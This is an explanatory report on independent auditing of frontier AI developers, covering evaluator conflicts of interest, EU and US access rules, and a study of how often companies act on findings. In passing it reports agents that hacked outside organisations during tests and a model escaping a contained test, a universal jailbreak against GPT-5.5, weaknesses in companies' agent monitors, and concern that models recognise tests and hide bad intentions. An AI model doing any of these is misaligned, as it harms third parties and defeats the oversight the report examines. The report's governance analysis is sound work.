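The largest sum announced so far comes from Anthropic and one of its customers, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Accenture would evaluate and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation As Safety Concerns Rise* (2026) describes the sums as commitments, a stronger term than Anthropic's "expects", and reports that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading.

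Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI. If its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be telling a company that pays them that a product their own colleagues rely on is flawed.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that payment should come from pooled or government sources, and that it would pay Accenture directly because neither yet exists. It also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

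There is a case for the arrangement. Accenture has many more people than any non-profit evaluator, and it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small firm with one big customer might not. As a heavy user of Claude, Accenture also has reason to want faults found, but it can ask Anthropic to fix them without telling the public.

### Can METR be a check on Anthropic?

When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, he gave METR as an example and compared the role to that of bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, for four reasons.

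Gyges considers personal ties the most serious conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands.

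The third objection concerns money. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it does take free tokens, which those companies sell and which Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also points to indirect ties between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split from, and later funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors expected this money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

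Finally, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges ranks this concern last, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests it may matter most. Friendships and shared donors might make some evaluators lenient, but any evaluator the company can dismiss has a reason to be careful about criticizing it.

METR's published work is the best evidence that it does not exist to flatter Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to its list of updates. In May it said that one of those reports had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In November it objected to Anthropic's public wording on how much AI had sped up the company's research, as Brinsa describes. METR also requires its staff to disclose conflicts of interest, and its reports list those it could not remove.

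The reply has gaps. Published criticisms can't show what METR decided not to say, and METR has acknowledged that complaining about redactions could affect its future access. Its rule on donations applies to the companies' employees but not their investors, so it doesn't cover the chain that Gyges describes. METR also disclosed that Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team assessing it in the autumn.

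Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's powers. But Gyges's conclusion goes too far if telling the public what a company would rather leave vague also counts as a check. METR has done that several times, and most of the obvious replacements would depend on Anthropic at least as much as METR does.

### Shared donors

The argument about METR also applies to much of the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that do or promote outside evaluation. It finds that many of them share donors, often connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable money where it does most good. Staff also move between the evaluators, the donors and the AI companies. For example, Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

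METR's policy asks staff to describe every conflict of interest in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole group, asking how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded charities that set up the organizations inspecting oil companies.

METR wrote that test to cover conflicts of interest among the staff on a particular assessment, and it's harder to apply to a network of donors. Bak-Coleman says his map of connections is not exhaustive, and he doesn't identify any case of a donor changing a finding. He mainly questions whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement, and a record free of such cases would only partly answer that question.

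It isn't clear which way such donors would push auditors. Someone with a stake in Anthropic may want reassuring reports about it, while someone who fears that AI will kill everyone may want alarming ones, and the same person can have both motives. A developer could reasonably object to a bias toward alarming reports. More donors from outside this circle would help with either bias.

### Telling readers who chose the auditor

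Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but until recently evaluators did it badly. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit report include a standard account of who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work.

They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against this list, giving each item 2 for full disclosure, 1 for a minimal mention and 0 for none. The average score was 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and pay, which they call integrity. Only three of the 20 reports mentioned selection or pay, and developers wrote all three. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research or the British institute scored zero on that item.

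These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. They also predate the notes on independence in METR's 2026 reports. An honest card for Larch's first audit would show that Larch chose the auditor, paid it, wrote the questions and will decide next year whether to hire it again. None of that proves the result wrong, but the hospital that bought the assistant would have read the result differently had it known this.

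### Rules on independence

The AI Evaluator Forum asks for more than disclosure. Its open letter of September 2026 sets out five conditions for embedded evaluation and has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The independence condition bars frontier developers from owning or governing an evaluator or having other significant business with it, and bars any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. Evaluators must also keep full editorial control. Another condition is that evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on even after they embarrass the company.

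The AI Evaluator Forum published the letter on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture, the largest user of Claude Code, seems to fail the condition about other business, unless its contract with Anthropic counts as insignificant.

The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. This protects the current year's fee, but next year's is still at risk. The letter's demand for secure funding is meant to address that risk, but the letter doesn't specify who should provide the money.

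The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of more detailed terms. METR used this standard for its report on AI agents inside four companies, and Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have also begun to adopt it. METR contributed to AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. It makes sense for evaluators to help write the rules because they know best which conditions they need, but they are less well placed to judge their own compliance. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the non-profit Fathom, describes independent evaluation as a growing but young field that does not yet provide the basis for trust that AI needs.

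### Pooled money and an overseer

Under pooled funding, modeled on the central fund in Gujarat, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their training spending, and a separate body would pay the evaluators. Who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. If developers sat on the body's board, or could each veto an evaluator, they would together regain much of the influence they had given up. The fund would also do little good if each company still chose its own evaluator from an approved list, because evaluators could still win work through a reputation for leniency.

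If a government pays the auditors, they don't depend on AI companies for money. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, discusses options for who designs the tests, including a government itself, a government working with contractors, and outside groups funded by grants. But an evaluator on a government grant depends on politicians, who may want their country's leading AI company to do well.

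An overseer would change the other side of the inequality by making a bad audit more likely to be caught and increasing what the auditor loses if it is. American accounting has had one since 2002, when Congress put the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, though three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of such a rule. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

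An overseer of AI auditors would have trouble finding independent staff, since most of the people who could judge METR's work have worked with METR, competed with it or taken a job at a developer. The overseer could still begin with back-checks. Evaluators would hand over their tests and transcripts, and the overseer would repeat a random fifth of the work and publish the differences. It would not need the developer's permission to repeat tests on models already on sale.

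## Whether the law can compel access

Only a law can give an auditor access to a model that its developer wants to keep private. The European Union has had such a law for frontier AI since August 2026, but by early December its officials had only asked companies for information. California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but do not require them to use any. Government testers in Britain and the United States work under agreements that a company may decline.

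| Regime | Who may demand access | To what | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents and models, including weights and source code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but signatories promise to bring in outside evaluators | Whatever is "adequate" for the evaluation | None of its own | Guides signatories' testing |
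| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly auditors, and researchers whom a regulator approves | Data from the largest online platforms, plus premises for auditors | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | Yearly audits, and a €120 million fine in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | No outside assessor | Not applicable | $1 million per violation of its other rules | No access power to use |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside assessor | Not applicable | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
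| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, though the government asks | Models up to 30 days before release | None in the order | Officials have used export controls as leverage |
| British AI Security Institute | Nobody | Whatever the company agrees to | None | Regular tests, with at least one refusal |

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

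Two texts set out how it can get access to a model: the European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the official wording of the Act, and the more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Suppose that Larch sells its assistant in Europe and the AI Office hears about the false reports. An investigation could go like this:

1. The AI Office asks Larch for documents and information, such as its test results. Larch risks a fine if it gives a false or incomplete answer.
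2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office consults a board of national representatives and opens an evaluation of the model. It can also open one to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.
3. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with Larch about its internal tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission issues a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. It can demand the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that Larch's employees have. It can also make Larch switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.
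5. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Larch can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission decides.

On paper, this is at least as much access to a model as any company has granted voluntarily. But Article 92 does not mention interviews with staff, so an evaluator might never meet the engineer who warned Larch's managers. The AI Office could still ask Larch in writing whether anyone had raised the problem.

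The public might also learn less from a compelled audit than from a voluntary one, because the experts must protect business secrets and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish what they find.

The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable experts, because it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as any owners, managers or staff they share with those providers. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all had agreements with developers in 2026. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a company reluctant to grant access could cite it to object to their appointment.

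If Larch refuses access, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is higher only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 per cent for refusing access, but the official text sets it at 3 per cent.

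A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales, and a company might pay that to keep a valuable secret. The power to keep a model off the market may therefore matter more. Under the July regulation, the Commission can block a model in urgent cases on preliminary evidence of an infringement, even before it opens formal proceedings. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the AI Office has no such power. Scannell also doubted that a ban would achieve much if Europeans could still reach the model over the internet, and that objection is harder to answer.

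### What the Commission has done so far

By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests in the summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin was relaying *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), which called the cases the first test of the limits of the AI Act.

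On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or slip to January. But the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A formal investigation of this kind is a step towards a fine. It would not by itself give an evaluator access to a model, and the Commission can demand access without opening an investigation. The decision to watch for is therefore an access order under Article 92, which would be the first time a government had used this law to make a frontier developer open a model to outside examination.

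The AI Office may also lack the staff to follow through. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened, because it exempts "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market or in service. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one that OpenAI used only internally.

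The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, and MLex reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

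Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, makes the most careful attempt to determine which internal uses of AI the Act covers. He argues that it exempts the work a company does before it puts a model to use internally, and models that it builds and uses solely for scientific research. He reads the Act as covering other internal uses because it applies to supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company that used an unreleased model in its legal department in Dublin would have to comply.

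Two difficulties remain. Developers use their best unreleased models largely to help build the next ones, and they can call that scientific research. They also do much of this work in California, which is hard to describe as use in the EU. Pistillo discusses other ways the Act could apply, such as when somebody in the EU uses the system's output, but he treats the question as open. He works for Apollo Research, which would benefit from a broad reading of the Act.

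The Commission has another argument that doesn't depend on whether internal use counts. Once a model falls under the Act, its developer must assess serious risks throughout the model's life, including development before release. Bloomberg's sources said the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that later goes on sale than for a prototype that never does.

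Three of the four safety claims that Apollo wants developers to support concern training, internal deployment or internal monitoring. If the exemption is broad, the Commission could compel access to the finished product but could have trouble obtaining the models and records needed to test those claims.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

An outside evaluator is more likely to gain access to a company under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) than under a Commission order. The Code is voluntary and describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and says Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

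Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators should get "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", a model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, computing power and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 working days in most cases. A signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries without their permission. This addresses Bucknall and colleagues' worry that companies could learn the test questions.

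The Code doesn't say when access to activations is appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues' three levels have no legal force. For now, the company decides first, and the AI Office may disagree later.

A company can forgo outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when it searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no credible evaluator would accept. An earlier draft was firmer and named the AI Office as a possible tester before release, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported.

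The Code's requirements can become stricter over time because "appropriate" measures can draw on best practice, which the Code defines as what providers themselves accept as the best method at the time. If most developers came to accept embedded evaluators, a signatory that refused them would find it harder to call its access adequate. The same definition also allows companies to keep the standard low if they all offer little access.

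The AI Office seems interested in raising the level of access that the law requires. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on evaluators with "employee-like access". It covers what evaluators should see, how long they should stay, who should settle disputes over scope and when a company may redact a report. Companies and evaluators are arguing over the same questions in their private contracts.

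The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. If the AI Office reads this strictly, Accenture could fail the financial test because of its contract with Anthropic, and an evaluator that can't work without a company's free tokens might fail the operational one.

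### Compelled audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The platforms must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, which goes further than Article 92 of the AI Act.

The Digital Services Act also requires auditors to be independent. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months, its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report and may remove confidential passages, but regulators get the full text.

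The platforms still choose and pay their auditors, though, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

Researchers have a separate route to the platforms' data, in which the platform does not choose who gets access. A researcher who wants non-public data to study a systemic risk applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence and security arrangements and then sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since October 2025. A similar procedure for AI companies could let a university team request a sample of Larch's logs without Larch's approval.

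In December 2025 the Commission imposed the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data. So the Commission will punish a company for shutting researchers out, but this case took two years, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

Christoph thinks the early cases led platforms to take the rules more seriously even before anyone paid a fine, once the Commission was asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He also notes that the officials behind those cases had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law.

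### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe in the framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose in the report that accompanies a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. As Pistillo notes, the law expressly covers risk from internal use, which the EU's AI Act does not mention.

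A company can comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. But if it promises in its framework to admit them and then refuses them access, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The risk to a company's reputation is probably the greater deterrent.

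California legislators had considered going further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. An early version required yearly third-party audits, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 does not. The amendments she and legislators agreed on brought it close to California's law.

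Some campaigners want to restore the audits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing research institute Brundage leads, endorsed an Illinois bill that builds on both laws. The bill would have someone verify that companies follow their own safety policies. That would be a scoped audit, since the company writes the policy it is checked against, but it would still be better than relying on the company's word.

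### Washington's informal licensing

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

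A government that can take a product off sale has little need for a formal right to test it. But that leverage belongs to officials, and the order gives independent auditors no way to use it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests are. The White House Accord mentions outside auditors, but it is a set of pledges.

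The proposals in Congress differ over who should do the testing. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy run the tests. Developers would have to hand over on request material such as code, training data and weights, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rules.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, relies less on government power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to reword that provision. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

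Letting anyone evaluate AI systems without a licence would help new organisations enter a field that has too few. It would also let a developer hire the most lenient evaluator it could find, unless another rule prevented that.

Legislators disagree about whether a national law should replace the states' rules. Transformer reports that earlier in 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo refused to co-sponsor Jay Obernolte's bill to replace them because it lacked "critical requirements" on safety. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions a summer report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

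### Government testers who have to ask

The British AI Security Institute has more technical expertise than most regulators but no power to demand a model, so it relies on companies' consent. With OpenAI's consent, it tested GPT-5.5, and in six hours of expert work its testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeated the model's safeguards against requests about hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not say whether the fix worked.

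Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the released model was safe, and pointed out that companies have no obligation to listen to testers. It did not argue that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, since the repaired safeguards may have been sound. A law could have required OpenAI to let the institute repeat its attack before the release. Repeating it might have taken another day.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then under an earlier name, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release. A company that declines to give access breaks no law in the United States or Britain. When Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute in September 2026, the known consequence was bad publicity. Refusing the American center could be riskier, because the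 US government has shown since June that it can restrict a model by other means.

### Would a mandate work?

A mandate is attractive mainly because every frontier developer would have to accept the same scrutiny, so none would be at a competitive disadvantage for being open. Competition for customers is unlikely to produce that result.

A legal right of access would also help evaluators speak freely, because they would not have to worry that a harsh report would end their work. When a company and an evaluator disagree about scope, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did in December, someone else could settle it. The Commission's regulation already forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation.

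Critics worry that compulsory audits become paperwork. Christoph sees this danger in the EU's system, and New York City's law on auditing hiring software is a common example. An auditor who has to check 40 legal duties may have no time to investigate a strange result in a transcript. Companies may also treat the legal minimum as the most they need to offer. A good statute would let the evaluator widen the inquiry when the evidence justifies it. Article 92 seems to allow this, because it ties access to the purpose of the evaluation rather than to a fixed list.

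Regulated companies can also capture the audit system by choosing lenient auditors, which is a risk under the Digital Services Act, or by shaping the standards, which is a risk under the Code of Practice. Article 92 protects better against capture because the Commission picks the experts, although the Commission may have its own political motives.

The shortage of auditors is a serious objection to only some mandates. Suppose ten developers each release three new models a year, and outside teams spend 20 working days testing each model for each of the four dangers the Code specifies (biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation). That makes 10 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 team-days a year, or about 11 teams working 220 days each. The field could probably manage that. But putting six embedded evaluators in each company would take 60 people, far more than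 METR's entire staff. A law could begin with the few developers closest to the state of the art and expand as more people learn the work.

In the United States, courts could also strike down a mandate under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly challenge a requirement to publish its opinion of its model's dangers. A requirement to give test results to a regulator looks safer, because the results are factual and nobody would have to publish them.

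The Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches apply to businesses too. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An American access law would need to provide a similar review, which would take time but need not defeat the audit.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay a company if it discloses the company's trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of having to pay compensation by stating in advance what auditors may see and publish, and by letting auditors read the most valuable material without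 releasing it.

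## Whether AI developers act on what evaluators find

Access to a company's models achieves little if the company ignores what the auditor reports. The most direct evidence on how companies respond is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, which Harvard's Belfer Center released on 18 November 2026. They searched the public record for signs that companies and policymakers had acted on evaluators' findings. For most of the serious findings, they found no adequate response from the company.

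### From 449 reports to 25 responses

The four researchers began with evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings in stages.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
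| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19 per cent |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85 per cent |
| Findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14 per cent |
| Findings without one | 154 | 86 per cent |

An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence and describe a possible safety hazard, as defined in frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies therefore can't easily dismiss the listed findings as concerns they don't share. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they could not change them later to get a more striking result.

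A response counted only if the company took a specific step to reduce the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly credit the finding. A promise to look into the problem would not count, nor would a fix announced without crediting whoever found the fault. The 154 findings may therefore include some that the company answered vaguely or with a measure too small for the problem.

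Two careful readers could disagree about whether a response is proportionate. Having two people code the same findings separately would test these judgements, but they would have to agree more than about 76 per cent of the time to show more than chance agreement. Because the categories are so lopsided, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree that often (0.86² + 0.14²). A few disputed cases would not overturn the main result, since at least 65 of the 154 findings would have to change category before most had an adequate public response.

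The researchers tracked policymakers separately and documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent). Only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response can mean

The Belfer Center study concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. The data support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that companies ignore 86 per cent of serious warnings.

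If a company publishes no response to an evaluator's findings, that is only weak evidence that it did nothing. It may fix a fault without telling anyone, perhaps to avoid explaining a safeguard to attackers or creating a record that a plaintiff could use. Public reporting is poor in any case. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and they cite analyses suggesting that reporting has got worse over time.

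Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of findings that companies act on, and d the share of those actions that they publish and credit to the evaluator. The study measures only the product:

r × d = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

If companies always publish and give credit when they act on a finding, they act on 14 per cent of findings. If they do so half the time, they act on 28 per cent, and if they do so a fifth of the time, they act on 70 per cent. We can't tell from the public record alone which of these figures is closest to the truth.

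Some findings may not need a fix. An evaluator might show that a model gives dangerous answers without safeguards, when the version the company sells already blocks them. The company might also retire the model before anyone finishes a fix. The criteria for significant risk should remove many trivial findings, but a significant risk may already have an adequate safeguard.

The count can also overstate evaluators' influence. Developers release new models every few months and keep improving their safeguards, so some of the 25 credited responses might have happened anyway. A company might credit an evaluator out of courtesy for a fault its own staff had already reported.

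The count can include only published findings, so it may overstate or understate how often developers act on what evaluators find. GovAI warns that an exit clause lets a developer limit the public record of an unfavorable audit to a statement that a review took place. GovAI also points out that METR's report on AI agents inside four companies leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. An evaluator might also drop a finding because the company fixed the fault before publication, and the count would then miss a case in which the developer acted.

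Companies had only a few months to respond publicly to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out. All the reports predate the autumn's agreements on embedded evaluators, so the study can't show whether evaluators inside a company have more influence.

Casper has long argued for giving auditors deeper access. He led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits and co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that proposed three levels of access. That is a reason to check the coding carefully, but the result doesn't straightforwardly support his case, because if companies leave most existing findings unanswered, deeper access might just produce more unanswered findings.

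After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the researchers recommend more than access. They call for formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault, verifying the repair and following up. These procedures would be useful even if companies are already fixing much more than they disclose, because outsiders could then see the repairs.

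### Changes that companies have documented

A few individual cases leave a clearer trail than the totals.

| Date | Outside finding | Company's response | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | METR questioned Anthropic's assurance about how it had trained Claude | Anthropic looked again and revised parts of its sabotage report | METR described the exchange in its review |
| 2025 | Reviewers suggested changes to OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | OpenAI changed its final experiment | OpenAI said which advice it took and why it rejected the rest |
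| February to March 2026 | METR objected to parts of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic revised the report | METR reviewed both versions and withdrew some objections |
| 2026 | The British AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards on hacking | OpenAI said it had repaired them | OpenAI's statement, though the institute could not properly test the final version |

The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, because there are two dated drafts of Anthropic's report, from 11 February and 3 March. In an appendix to each of its reviews, METR described how the reviews differed. METR expected the public version of the report to match the March draft in content, and promised a new review if any other changes materially affected its opinions.

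But the change in that case was to a written argument. A company can satisfy a reviewer by making a weaker claim, which makes the report more honest but doesn't change the model. METR had also recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it can disguise bad intentions in its reasoning.

The Belfer researchers' definition would probably exclude the first three cases, since revising a report or an experiment is not a change to a model, a safeguard or a restriction on access. It would probably include the GPT-5.5 repair, although the institute that found the fault could not confirm that the repair worked. A count based on that definition therefore misses some of the evaluators' influence and may include repairs that don't work.

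In 2026, METR tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found weaknesses. Only repeat tests could establish that the companies had fixed them all.

Influence is harder to trace when a company changes its approach between two reports. In May 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking large speed-ups short of full automation. Anthropic's next report, in August, addressed the size of the speed-up, as Brinsa describes. This looks like a response to the criticism, but Anthropic might have estimated the speed-up without METR's prompting, because its own safety policy, in the version that took effect in July, already required it to watch for a doubling.

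Releases that a company changed because of an independent evaluator are even harder to find. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but at the US government's request. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, less than four weeks after METR published a worrying report about the company.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is a good test of whether developers act on findings, because the evaluators had unusual access and the finding was alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measures from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented", but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use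 Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

Alongside its estimate of a doubled pace, METR said that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR said it could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation. According to Lorica, METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

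METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

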